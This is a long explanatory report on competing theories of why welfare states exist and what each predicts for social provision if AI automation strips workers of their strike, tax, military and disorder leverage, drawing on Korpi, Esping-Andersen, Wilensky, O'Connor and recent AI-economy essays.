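# Theories of the welfare state and what they predict if labor loses its leverage

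## The welfare state and the sources of labor's leverage

The welfare state is the set of public programs that pay incomes or provide services to people in old age, sickness, unemployment or poverty. Every rich democracy has one, and it usually takes up the largest part of the budget. Scholars have argued for decades about why it exists. Organized workers may have won it, industrial economies may have needed it, elites may have granted it to head off revolt, or voters may have chosen it. This was long a debate about the past, but AI gives it practical importance. If machines come to do nearly all valuable work, some of governments' reasons for supporting ordinary people will disappear and others will remain, and the theories differ on which of those reasons mattered.

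### What the welfare state is and how it grew

The term "welfare state" is more recent than the institutions it describes. *The Welfare State in Historical Perspective* (1961), by the historian Asa Briggs, traces the term to Britain under the Labour government after 1945 and gives the definition that later writers cite most. Under that definition, a welfare state uses organized power to modify market forces. It guarantees families a minimum income "irrespective of the market value of their work or property", protects them against contingencies such as sickness and old age, and offers all citizens the best available standard in an agreed range of services. The income guarantee was designed for a world in which most people's work had a market value and only a minority needed support, but AI could leave nearly everyone needing it.

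Programs come in three main forms. In contributory insurance, workers and their employers pay into a fund, which pays contributors when they fall ill, retire or lose a job. Means-tested assistance goes to people whose income is below some limit, whether or not they ever paid in. Universal benefits and services go to everyone in a broad category, such as all parents or all residents who need a doctor, and are usually funded by general taxation. These differences matter a good deal if jobs vanish, because a person who never had a job has no contribution record, and insurance in its usual form would pay them nothing. Assistance would still cover that person, but its total cost would grow rapidly. Universal programs don't depend on anyone's work history, but the state still has to find the revenue for them. A universal basic income, meaning a regular cash payment to everyone with no work or means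 test, is the most extreme version of a universal program.

Germany set up compulsory sickness insurance for workers in 1883, and other industrializing countries followed with insurance and pensions of their own. The sums were small, and in 1880 even the leading countries had spent only about 1 percent of GDP or less on what would now count as social provision. Figures that old are rough, because Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on social spending by governments* reaches back to 1880 only by joining modern statistics to one historian's estimates. The encyclopedia article *Welfare state* credits the two world wars and the Great Depression with starting the expansion, but much of the growth in spending came later. In 17 countries with early enough data, public social spending rose from 7.9 percent of GDP in 1960 to 17.9 percent in 2000, according to *Social spending*, a summary from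 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD average was 20 percent in 2019, rose to 23 percent in the first year of the pandemic, and fell to an estimated 20.5 percent in 2022.

Countries vary widely around that average. In 2024 Austria, Finland and France each spent just over 30 percent of GDP, while Chile, Ireland, Mexico and a few others spent 15 percent or less. The United States also has unusually high private social spending, mostly on health insurance and pensions, which came to 12.8 percent of its GDP in 2021, against an OECD average of 3.5 percent. Much of that reaches Americans through an employer, so they lose this protection when they lose their jobs, even if no politician has decided to cut anything.

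The economic historian Peter Lindert provides the most useful evidence on whether a country could afford to support most of its people. *Real and Imagined Threats to the Welfare State* (Lindert 2016) defines a welfare state more narrowly than this report does, counting only democracies whose tax-funded transfers exceed 20 percent of GDP. About a dozen countries have met that definition since the Second World War. Across 19 countries and ten decades, Lindert found no significant negative relationship between a country's social spending at the start of a decade and either the level or the growth of its income per person. Lindert concedes that these are correlations rather than experimental results, and they come from economies in which most people worked. Still, they suggest that the binding constraint on generosity has been political, and therefore that generosity depends largely on who can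 make a government pay.

### Five kinds of leverage

Leverage is the ability to harm the interests of decision-makers, which gives them a reason to make concessions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up", which Dorrell quotes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* as a neat summary of the danger. But labor has at least five separate sources of leverage, and AI does not affect them all in the same way.

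The most obvious source of leverage is the ability to withhold work. A strike deprives an employer of the output that the strikers would have produced. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. American dockworkers struck in 2024 for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and trucks, and won protections against fully automated equipment instead. Both unions used their leverage while they still had it. AI removes this source directly, because a port with fully automated cranes loses very little when crane drivers strike.

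Workers also gain leverage from paying taxes on their wages. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. A state that depends on this revenue has a lasting interest in keeping people healthy, trained and employed, even if nobody protests. AI directly removes this source of leverage too, because the tax base shrinks as total wages fall. Governments can tax capital instead, and probably would have to. Dorrell worries that a state that gets its income from a handful of technology companies may come to listen mainly to them. Political scientists have long studied something similar in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work.

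Military service is another source of leverage, because governments that fight with mass armies need many fit and reasonably willing recruits. This is one reason the world wars feature so prominently in histories of social policy. Many countries gave up conscription long before AI was capable, so this source had already weakened. Whether the remaining leverage lasts depends on military robots and autonomous weapons, which may not arrive at the same time as office automation.

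People without jobs can still threaten disorder, and they have more time to riot and perhaps less to lose. Miranda Bogen, who directs a research group on AI governance, and the economist Tyler Cowen both told audiences to expect popular resistance to automation, and Dorrell also finds it likely. Such resistance may not produce benefits. German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. AI affects this source of leverage indirectly, through the people who suppress disorder. Regimes have often fallen when soldiers or police refused to fire on a crowd. If machines do the policing, rulers no longer need to worry about that refusal.

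Voting is the last of the five sources of leverage, and the only one that the law gives out equally. Voters can remove officeholders, and each vote counts the same whether or not the voter's labor is worth anything. They still use this power. The US midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI buildout, as Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026). Automation doesn't take away anyone's vote, but it may change how much money is spent opposing what workers vote for. Skills are spread fairly evenly, since each person has only one brain, but ownership is not. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of public stock above 0.9, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026),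 an economic survey of proposed policies. An economy that pays owners and hardly pays workers would move income inequality toward the levels seen in wealth and stock holdings, and owners could spend that income on lobbying, media and campaigns.

### Which theory needs which leverage

Each of the four theories puts its weight on a different part of this list.

| Theory | Its claim | Leverage it relies on | What is left if nobody needs human labor |
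|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-power theory (scholars call it power resources theory) | Unions and left parties won social provision against the resistance of employers and the right. | Strikes, and votes that unions help to organize | Votes, without the strikes behind them |
| Industrial-need theory | Industrial economies required social provision in order to function. | Usefulness: work, wage taxes, military service | Very little |
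| Preemption theory | Elites grant social provision to reduce the risk of revolt. | Disorder | The threat, for as long as rulers cannot suppress it cheaply |
| Voting theory | Social provision follows from the interests of the voters who decide elections. | Votes | Votes, for as long as elections are real |

Industrial-need theory fits the word "leverage" least well because it involves no threat from workers. An employer who depends on healthy staff has a reason to keep them healthy even if they never ask, since neglecting them hurts the business without any action on their part. Although this is the gentlest account of how the welfare state began, its prediction may be the bleakest if employers stop needing workers, because workers would then have nothing to bargain with.

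### Partial and full irrelevance

Labor irrelevance is a condition in which AI and robots do nearly all valuable work, so that withholding human labor costs employers and the state little. It can be partial or full, and the gap between the two is larger than it sounds. Growiec and colleagues offer a clean way to see it. In their model, output needs physical capital (machines, computers, robots) plus instructions telling the capital what to do. The instructions, $S$, come from human cognitive work $H$ and from AI:

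$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on human work and $\omega$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\omega$ is below zero, AI is a tool and people are indispensable, because $S$ falls to zero when $H$ does, however much AI there is. When $\omega$ is between zero and one, AI can do the job alone.

The model is about income distribution, but it applies equally well to strikes. Let $\beta$ and $\omega$ both equal one half, and suppose every human stops work at once. If the economy has equal amounts of human and AI input, the strike reduces $S$ by 75 percent. With a hundred times as much AI as human input, the loss is about 17 percent, and with ten thousand times as much it is 2 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that once AI can substitute for people, strikes become less effective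 as the amount of AI grows, even if striking remains legal. In this full case the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, also falls, and Growiec and colleagues expect the share going to computers and robots to approach 100 percent.

In the partial case, AI has fully taken over some essential tasks while others still require a person. Workers whose tasks machines can do have lost their leverage, but those who do the remaining tasks can halt everything and may be in a stronger position than before. These could well be manual workers, since Growiec and colleagues allow that replacing human hands may take longer than replacing brains. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose model Dorrell describes, find that wages can keep rising as long as some tasks stay out of reach and investment keeps up with automation, but that if automation outruns investment,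 wages can collapse well before the last task is automated.

A lot therefore depends on speed. In early 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, described a gradual scenario in which many displaced workers retrain and the economy avoids mass joblessness. In his rapid scenario, a large part of the population becomes "essentially unemployable" (Axios, *Fed governor Barr*, 2026). Barr thought the research fitted the gradual scenario better.

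### Where things stood in late 2026

Employee compensation, which covers wages and benefits, made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). A narrower official measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, was at a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

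AI can't have caused most of this decline, because most of it came before chatbots existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the narrower measure was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and had mostly stayed between about 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline reflects weaker bargaining power, automation, or a change in how business income is recorded, as *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) explains. A falling share also doesn't mean that pay is falling, because the share drops whenever profits grow faster than compensation, and profits have been growing much faster.

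The labor share measures what workers receive, which is a poor guide to how much they could disrupt the economy by stopping work. Evidence from late 2026 shows fairly clearly that employers still need people. Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far and saw some evidence of AI adding jobs, though there were signs of substitution among younger and less experienced workers. In early December, weekly claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in decades. Growiec and colleagues attribute AI's modest economic effects to slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganize around it. If they are right, the current low level of displacement is temporary. For now, the United States looks like an economy that uses AI mainly as a tool, with partial irrelevance in some entry-level work.

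### Why one past allows several futures

Theories of the welfare state that explain the same history disagree about what comes next because the causes they name used to occur together. Germany in 1883 had fast-growing factories, a socialist movement, a chancellor who feared that movement, and a parliament elected by adult men, so the cause that each theory emphasizes was present. Derek Fraser's *The Evolution of the British Welfare State* sorts the writing on Britain alone into eight perspectives and warns that they are not mutually exclusive.

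A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Suppose social provision $P$ depends on how badly the economy needs people's work ($W$), how much disorder they could cause ($D$) and how much their votes count ($V$):

$$P = aW + bD + cV$$

If industrialization raised all three together, so that each always equaled some common level $x$, then $P = (a+b+c)\,x$ throughout the record, and any split of the sum between $a$, $b$ and $c$ fits perfectly. If labor becomes fully irrelevant, $W$ falls to zero and the other two at first stay where they were. Provision becomes $(b+c)\,x$, which could be anywhere from nearly none to nearly all of the old level.

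Adding the causes together may also be too optimistic. Votes may have produced pensions only where unions got people to the polls and kept parties to their promises. In that case the causes multiply, as in $P = kWV$, where $P$ is pensions, $W$ is labor's leverage and $V$ is voting power. If $W$ falls to zero, so does $P$, even though every citizen can still vote. A theory based on voting alone could therefore fit every election of the last century and still fail once labor loses its leverage.

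Settling this question requires evidence from places where the causes did not all rise together, such as an oil state that could fund itself without its people's work, or a region whose economy depended on laborers who were not allowed to vote.

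## The theory that organized labor won the welfare state

Labor-power theory took shape in the late 1970s and 1980s in books by the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi, the American John Stephens and the Dane Gøsta Esping-Andersen. Sick and jobless workers fared far better in Sweden than in the United States, though both countries were thoroughly industrial, and all three writers attributed much of the difference to how well workers had organized. Their explanation challenged the leading view of the postwar decades, which held that industrial societies needed much the same social programs, whoever governed them.

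### How numbers become entitlements

*Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (Korpi 2006), a late restatement of the theory, defines power resources as the means by which people can reward or punish others. In a conflict, employers have capital, which a few people can accumulate, while employees have mainly their ability to work. A single employee is weak against an employer, so workers gain much more than owners do from acting together.

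People in badly paid jobs face more unemployment, accidents and poverty, and they have the least money to cope with them. The well-off prefer to insure themselves privately, because they can afford it and their risks are low. Everyone else does better when the state decides who gets support, because they can outvote the well-off. The theory holds that workers therefore form unions, unions back left parties, and left parties in government pass laws that entitle citizens to an income when they are old, ill or out of work.

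In Korpi's view, workers remain weaker than capital in every capitalist country, and organizing only makes them less weak. Both sides can also gain from a compromise, as they did in Sweden in the 1930s, when wage earners got full employment and the most efficient firms got good conditions in which to expand.

Esping-Andersen (1990), in *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State*, adds a feedback loop. People who live entirely on wages have to compete for jobs, which makes them hard to organize. Benefits ease that pressure, so each reform makes the next one easier to win. The German economist Eduard Heimann similarly argued in 1929 that even reforms conservatives intended to pacify workers would shift power toward the workers. Presumably the loop can also run backward, with each cut leaving people less able to resist the next.

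### Decommodification and the three regimes

In Esping-Andersen's terms, workers are commodities when they must sell their labor to live, and decommodification is the degree to which they can live decently without selling it. At a minimum, he argues, citizens should be able to stop working "freely, and without potential loss of jobs, income, or general welfare" when they think it necessary for their health, family, age or education. Academics and civil servants usually had sick leave on roughly these terms already.

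Total spending is a poor measure of this. Austria spent a large share of its budget on privileged civil servants, and British spending rose under Margaret Thatcher almost entirely because so many people were out of work. In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism*, Esping-Andersen (1990) therefore scored the rules for pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits in 18 countries in 1980. The pension score, for example, combined the minimum and standard pensions as a share of a normal wage, the years of contributions required, and the share of the cost that individuals paid. He counted benefit levels double and weighted scores down for programs that reached few people. The totals ran from 13.0 in Australia to 39.1 in Sweden, and the countries fell into three rough groups, or regimes.

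| Regime | How people usually qualify | Where the middle class gets its protection | Scores in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | By proving need, or through modest general benefits | Private insurance and employers' plans | Australia 13.0, United States 13.8, Canada 22.0, Britain 23.4 |
| Corporatist | By working and contributing, often in a separate scheme for each occupation | Its own public schemes | Italy 24.1, France 27.5, Germany 27.7, Austria 31.1 |
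| Social democratic | By being a citizen or resident, with extra benefits tied to past earnings | The same public system as manual workers | Denmark 38.1, Norway 38.3, Sweden 39.1 |

The strength of the left explains about 40 percent of the variation in these scores. That is a lot for a single cause, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and Esping-Andersen's main candidate for the rest is coalitions. The traditional working class has almost never been a majority of voters, so labor parties needed allies. In Sweden and Norway, they allied with small farmers, who supported a full-employment welfare state in return for farm price subsidies. Austrian workers were about as well organized as Swedish ones, but conservatives had already won over Austria's rural voters. After the Second World War, white-collar employees became the pivotal group. Scandinavian governments kept them in the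 public system by adding generous earnings-related benefits to the flat-rate ones. Britain kept its public benefits modest, and better-paid employees bought protection outside the public system.

Denmark and Australia show that left parties can win the same share of the vote and end up with very different welfare states. By Korpi's figures, left parties averaged 47 percent of the vote in both countries between 1945 and 1990. Denmark's proportional elections gave them about half of all cabinet seats over the period, while Australia's electoral system gave them about a third. Denmark ended up with almost three times Australia's decommodification score. Cabinet seats can't fully explain the difference, because the Australian labor movement itself favored means-tested benefits as a way of helping those who really needed it.

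All of this evidence comes from a small number of rich countries. Esping-Andersen concedes that the early statistical studies supporting the theory, including his own and those by Stephens and Korpi, did not fully test it against its strongest rivals. A regression with 18 cases has limited power to separate the effects of competing causes.

### Whether employers wanted it too

In the 1990s a group of scholars began to argue that the theory was wrong about employers. A machinist who spends years learning one company's equipment can't use that knowledge anywhere else, so learning it is risky if the job might disappear. A sensible worker will learn something portable instead, unless someone guarantees an income after a job loss. A single firm can't credibly promise that, because it might fail itself. Estevez-Abe, Iversen and Soskice, in *Social Protection and the Formation of Skills* (2001),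 conclude that social protection can fix this market failure, and that employers who need specialized workers have good reason to want it.

The chapter appeared in Peter Hall and David Soskice's edited book, which divides rich economies into two types. Coordinated economies such as Germany's rely on specialized skills and have large welfare states, while liberal economies such as the United States rely on portable skills and have small welfare states. Supporting cases came from the policy historians Isabela Mares, who studied French and German employers, and Peter Swenson, who argued that Swedish Social Democrats held power for decades partly because leading employers were content with them.

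Korpi's 2006 article replies to these critics mainly by distinguishing protagonists, who put a reform on the agenda, from consenters, who accept it once others have done so, and antagonists, who keep fighting it. An employer who accepts a reform at the last stage may simply be making the best of something it could not stop. Korpi then cites the critics' own findings to support his case. Mares concluded that employers "were not 'agenda setters'", except on German disability insurance in the 1880s. Swenson found that employers rarely took the initiative in either Sweden or the United States.

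Swedish archives cast doubt on employers' supposed contentment. From 1933 to 1953, the heads of the country's five largest multinationals ran an informal Directors' Club that tried to rally opposition to the Social Democratic government. Business secretly supplied most of the Conservative Party's money into the 1950s. Employers also campaigned against the supplementary pension, which passed by a single vote in 1959. Their week-long lockout in 1980 was one of the largest in any country, relative to the labor force.

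Korpi adds a statistical test. If employers drove the process in order to protect skills, unemployment insurance should be the most generous program in coordinated economies, since losing the job is what makes a specialized skill worthless. Instead, between 1950 and 1990 an average production worker in those countries got 71 percent of the usual wage after a work accident, 65 percent when sick and only 47 percent when unemployed. Unemployment insurance was also typically the last of the three to become law. Korpi argues that this is because it raises the lowest wage people will accept, which reduces profits. This test is weaker than the archival evidence, since a government might pay the unemployed less simply because an injury is easier to verify than an unsuccessful job search.

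Korpi has the stronger argument about who started the process. The two camps disagree less than they seem to about what keeps it going, since both think employers in coordinated economies came to accept large welfare states, and both give employers a reason that AI could remove. If firms supported insurance because they needed specialized workers, they can stop once machines have the skills, and if they consented because unions and left governments had narrowed their options, they can stop consenting when that pressure eases.

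The difference matters more while automation is partial. Iversen and Soskice (2015) expect governments to maintain insurance in advanced sectors, where companies and employees both invest heavily in company-specific skills, and support for low-skill workers to depend on party politics. On that view, specialists who were still indispensable would keep good coverage while everyone else competed for the rest.

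### What happens when strikes stop working

In the strict version of labor-power theory, labor's political power and the welfare state both depend on workers' leverage in the workplace. As strikes become less effective, fewer people see a point in joining a union. Union income is roughly the number of members times the average wage times the dues rate. If membership halves and members' wages fall by a fifth, income falls by 60 percent, leaving less money for organizers, campaigns and getting people to the polls. Left parties then lose elections or look for richer supporters, and welfare provision erodes.

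Industrial robots have already mildly weakened organized labor's political influence in the United States. In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) compared US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014, using robot adoption in Europe to separate the effect of technology from local conditions. One more robot per thousand workers lowered union membership and workers' campaign contributions. It also made the district's member of Congress one to two percentage points less likely to vote with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Strikes did not measurably change.

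Unions in western Europe weakened as well. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) estimated union membership by region in 15 countries from 2002 to 2018. Membership fell where exposure to robots was greater, because jobs moved out of heavily unionized industries. Within the automating industries, they found no clear evidence of a systematic decline. This suggests that unions mostly lost workplaces rather than the loyalty of the workers still in them. That bodes badly for unions in the strict version, because full labor irrelevance would eliminate those workplaces too.

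The most generous welfare states have a further weakness. Esping-Andersen describes the Scandinavian model as both committed to full employment and entirely dependent on it, since the model can pay for itself only if most people work and few live on transfers. If employment fell, a government could tax capital instead, but the unions that might press for such a tax would be running out of money at the same time.

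### Whether organization can outlast the workplace

A looser version of the theory treats the workplace as just the most convenient place to organize. Some history supports this. Esping-Andersen points out that workers first mobilized through guilds, churches, ethnic groups and shared languages, and that Dutch workers still organized along religious lines long after industrialization. The farmers who helped build the Swedish welfare state weren't unionized employees either, but their party had enough seats to be worth bargaining with.

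People who no longer work could organize as benefit claimants, tenants, patients or party members, and they might be keen to. IZA World of Labor's *robots restructuring and union retreat* attributes the decline of unions to the structure of modern employment, not to a loss of interest in collective action. But the members of a claimants' association don't meet every day as factory workers did, and it can't collect dues from a payroll. More importantly, it can't punish anyone economically. By Korpi's definition, its power resources are votes and whatever trouble it can cause, so the looser version ends up close to the voting theory, with the influence of those votes depending on organization.

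The religious precedent also offers limited encouragement. Korpi argues that church-based parties in continental Europe expanded social provision mainly when a strong left was competing with them for workers' votes. In Italy, the Christian Democrats governed for decades while the Cold War kept the large Communist Party out of office, and the basic unemployment benefit shrank to less than a tenth of the wage. Organization survived there, but the governing party faced little risk of being replaced.

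Some reformers want to build new organizations while workers still have leverage. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes an automatic levy that would give each worker a portable fund to spend on union membership, training or legal help. Organizing would no longer depend on staying with one employer, but it would still depend on employment, so someone who never found a first job would need another way to take part.

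### Leicht on leverage and delayed decline

*AI & Jobs*, an essay by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes three positions on how much democracy and welfare depend on leverage. The "thin veneer" view adds the threat of revolt to the strict version of labor-power theory. It holds that democracy and welfare exist because ordinary people can withhold their labor or revolt, and that both will disappear if people lose that power. In describing this view, Leicht rebuts the common reply that companies will always need customers. If people live on benefits, the government has to tax the money they spend from someone else, who could have spent it directly.

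The opposite extreme is "deep utopia", the view that societies share generously when they can afford to. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend it in *Life after work*, written on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company that openly aims to automate all jobs. They expect the long rise in social spending to continue, and calculate that Social Security could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year if US output rose tenfold and tax revenue kept pace. They answer the worry that the rich would block this by arguing that the rich would already have abolished redistribution if they could.

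A labor-power theorist can respond that the rich failed to abolish redistribution during a century in which they faced unions, mass parties and strikes, so the record can't show what happens without that opposition. Leicht makes a milder version of this objection, that the trend needs a cause, but also grants that the trend survived the shift from mass armies to small professional ones.

Leicht favors a position in between, the "thick veneer". Laws, habits and bureaucracies tend to persist, so they might work quite well for some years after full automation. But people gradually lose the sense that they share a common situation. They accept taxes for unemployment insurance partly because they have jobs and can picture losing them. Once a small group owns nearly everything and the rest have never worked, the owners may come to see benefits as charity for strangers. By the time cuts come, people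 can no longer reverse them through strikes or boycotts. Because the decline is slow at first and then hard to undo, Leicht wants automation to go no faster than institutions can adapt. Leicht also doubts that the technology is heading toward full automation.

The delay is plausible, but the evidence offered for the eventual decline is thin. Leicht cites the American cuts to foreign aid as proof that even small, effective programs are vulnerable. But the people who lost that aid were foreigners who couldn't vote in American elections and had almost no other leverage, while displaced citizens would still have the vote. Esping-Andersen's work gives another reason to doubt the decline. In the 1980s, hostility to the welfare state was weakest where spending was heaviest, because the middle class benefited too. If AI displaced lawyers and accountants along with drivers, the people living on benefits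 would include many with the skills to run a political campaign.

### What the theory predicts

The strict version predicts a long decline in provision toward a low minimum, though probably not to zero. By Korpi's classification, the United States had no left party in its cabinets from 1945 to 1990, yet it still scored about a third as high as Sweden on decommodification. The minimum may be lower than the American level, since American workers had unions and useful labor throughout that period. Benefits could also shrink without anyone cutting them. If wages fell by half, even a benefit set at 80 percent of the going wage would pay only 40 percent of the old wage. The looser version predicts that the better people organize outside work, the more provision would survive.

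The losses would be uneven. Pensioners and people with long contribution records have legal claims to benefits, and voters are used to defending those claims. Workers in the few jobs that machines can't do would keep some bargaining power. Young people who never got a job would have neither legal claims nor bargaining power, and would probably depend on means-tested help of the liberal kind. Countries whose middle classes rely on public benefits should resist cuts longest.

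The theory predicts a slow sequence in which unions weaken, then left parties lose office or change their program, and then benefits fall. Korpi and the sociologist Joakim Palme looked for this class pattern in benefit cuts across 18 countries between 1975 and 1995. Esping-Andersen warns that five or ten years of left government can be too short to show results, and a few years of labor weakness may be too short as well. Stable benefits in the first decade after full automation would therefore be little evidence either way. The terms that governments offered new entrants to the system would be a better early sign.

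The strongest evidence against the theory would be a country where paid work, unions and left parties had all declined sharply, but benefits for people with no work history had kept their purchasing power for a couple of decades. Defenders of the looser version could always explain this by crediting some association for the benefits. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure membership, funds and turnout before they knew what had happened to benefits.

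## The theory that industrial economies needed it

Before Korpi and Esping-Andersen emphasized class conflict, most social scientists thought that industrialization produced welfare states. In the early 1960s the American economist Clark Kerr and colleagues argued that industrial technology pushes every country that adopts it toward similar institutions, whatever its traditions or ideology. The sociologist Harold Wilensky applied this "logic of industrialism" to social programs in *The Welfare State and Equality* (1975). He attributed "the general emergence of the welfare state" to economic growth and to the aging populations and larger bureaucracies that growth brings.

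The theory yields two opposite forecasts when applied to AI, because its proponents never had to specify whose need they meant. Industry needed workers, and the people it uprooted needed support.

### How industry creates the need

On a family farm, grandparents and disabled relatives could usually do some work, and they ate from the same land as everyone else. As factories spread, workers moved to towns, families became smaller and more scattered, and employers preferred people who were young and recently trained. The old and the sick lost their chance to earn just as their relatives became less able to support them. According to this theory, as Quadagno describes it in *Theories of the Welfare State* (1987), the state expands "more or less automatically" to provide for them, because growth also produces a surplus to tax and a bureaucracy to deliver the benefits.

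Wealth raises spending in other ways too. The German economist Adolph Wagner proposed in 1883 that the public sector grows faster than the private one as incomes rise. One likely reason, according to the chapter *Theoretical perspectives on the welfare state*, is that richer households want more services and are more willing to pay taxes for them. Falling birth rates also create support for pensions among people who are decades from retirement, because they have fewer children to rely on in old age and fewer siblings to share the cost of supporting their parents.

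Employers also benefit, because public support for people whom industry can't use frees firms to build a specialized, skilled workforce. A company can replace a tired machinist of 65 with a better-trained one of 25 without leaving the older one to starve. While nearly every family had someone in work, nobody had much reason to distinguish the benefit to employers from the benefit to the machinist.

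### Whether wealth and aging explain the spending

Wilensky compared social spending in some 60 rich and poor countries in the mid-1960s. He tested whether national wealth, the share of old people or the political system best explained the differences. Wealth and aging had strong effects, and political variables had hardly any.

The political scientists Francis Castles and Robert McKinlay objected that such samples contain two clusters, one of rich countries and one of very poor ones. A line drawn between the clusters shows only that rich countries can afford more than countries that can barely feed their people. A fair test is whether the same pattern appears among rich countries alone.

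DeViney (1987), in *Sector Models of the Welfare State*, tested Wilensky's result on 18 industrial democracies, and it partly held up. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 1.8 percentage points of GDP in extra social spending. Union membership and left parties' seats in parliament had no detectable effect on total spending. DeViney also examined the rules of five separate programs, using decommodification scores that Esping-Andersen had published in 1981. Each score is the share of people covered multiplied by the ratio of the benefit to a production worker's pay. Disability rules were related to unions and left parties, but not to the age structure. No theory explained unemployment benefits well, which is a problem because automation would test those benefits first. With only 18 countries, all of these estimates are rough.

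The timing of the first programs also fits the theory badly. David Collier and Richard Messick studied 59 countries and found that the least modernized started social security when under 5 percent of their workers were in industry. They suspected that governments in late-developing countries had found social security an easy way to tax people and weaken labor movements. Jerald Hage and Robert Hanneman compared Germany, Britain, France and Italy, and concluded that new hardships lead to spending only through some political mechanism.

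Researchers still disagree about whether spending rises regardless of politics. *Social Security and Democracy*, by Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, found that countries with very different political histories can end up with the same pension policy. Huber, Ragin and Stephens found that Christian democratic parties, social democratic parties and constitutions all affected welfare effort. Wilensky himself later used continuing industrialization to explain what rich countries have in common, and national bargaining among unions, employers and governments to explain how they differ (*Postindustrialism and Postmaterialism*, 2003). That seems about right, because wealth and aging explain fairly well why Denmark and Australia both have pensions, but not why Denmark's benefits are so much better.

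### The Marxist version

Marxist writers of the 1970s agreed that capitalism needed the welfare state but doubted that everyone gained from it. In *The Fiscal Crisis of the State* (1973), the American economist James O'Connor argued that the capitalist state has to keep capital profitable and the social order legitimate. To keep capital profitable, it pays for research, transport, and the education and social insurance that make labor more productive. To keep the social order legitimate, it pays for public assistance and for food and housing subsidies for people who add nothing to profits. That spending keeps the surplus population under control and gives companies extra customers.

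The two jobs compete for money. The state receives little of the profit in good years and has to support laid-off workers in bad ones, so its costs exceed its revenue.

The German sociologist Claus Offe saw a similar conflict in the labor market. Employers need people who have to work for a wage to live, but those people could not get through illness or unemployment unless the state made them a little less dependent on selling their labor. Offe described the postwar welfare state as a bargain in which workers accepted capitalism because its profits paid for their benefits, and employers accepted the benefits because they kept the workforce healthy and compliant.

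Full automation would remove the employers' half of that bargain. In O'Connor's terms, the state would lose its reason to make labor productive, and the surplus population would grow to include almost everyone. The remaining support would probably look more like public assistance than insurance, and its level would depend on how much was needed to prevent unrest.

### If the need was for workers

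The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can affect who holds power. Governments build schools and safety nets partly because productive citizens pay more tax. In this account, once AI supplies the revenue, as oil does in some countries today, those investments stop paying off and governments stop making them.

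Drago and Laine have a good reply to the common hope that some jobs will survive because people prefer humans in them. Most parents would rather have a human teacher for their children, and may always feel that way. But if the state gains nothing from educated workers, it has no financial reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay a teacher themselves.

The effect on revenue is easy to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a proposal for taxing AI use, borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labor, as a share of GDP:

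$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of national income, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxes shrink the taxable labor base. If $\varepsilon$ is one half, the ceiling is about 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income, and below 10 percent when capital receives 90 percent.

Irwin and colleagues propose making up the loss with a surcharge on AI services, which governments would collect where customers use the services. This could restore a state's ability to pay for social provision, but not its financial motive, because a government that relies on AI taxes earns no more when its citizens are healthy or well trained. Irwin and colleagues recognize this problem and want governments to adopt the tax before they lose that motive.

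But the needs of industrial economies leave much of this spending unexplained. In DeViney's 18 countries, old-age pensions made up 52.7 percent of all spending on social benefits, and few pensioners will ever earn a government its money back. Pensions did help employers by moving older workers out of jobs, but a government that wanted only that could have spent far less than rich countries do. The power to vote is an obvious candidate for explaining the rest.

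Drago and Laine largely accept this. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, and they cite Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil. Their bleak forecast therefore applies mainly to autocracies, and for democracies it depends on whether elections still influence what governments do.

They also warn that a country that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Lindert's finding that high social spending didn't slow growth is somewhat reassuring, at least for economies where most people work.

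### If provision follows wealth and aging

Barnett and colleagues start from the same loss of usefulness but expect the opposite result. They cite child labor as a precedent. Farm children once worked from as young as five because their families couldn't afford to let them play. Machines made families rich enough to do without the children's wages, and societies then banned most child labor and built schools. Barnett and colleagues add that richer countries have consistently spent more on groups for whom work is "most burdensome and least useful", such as the elderly, disabled people and parents of young children. Full automation would put nearly every adult in that category, so they expect governments to extend support to them too.

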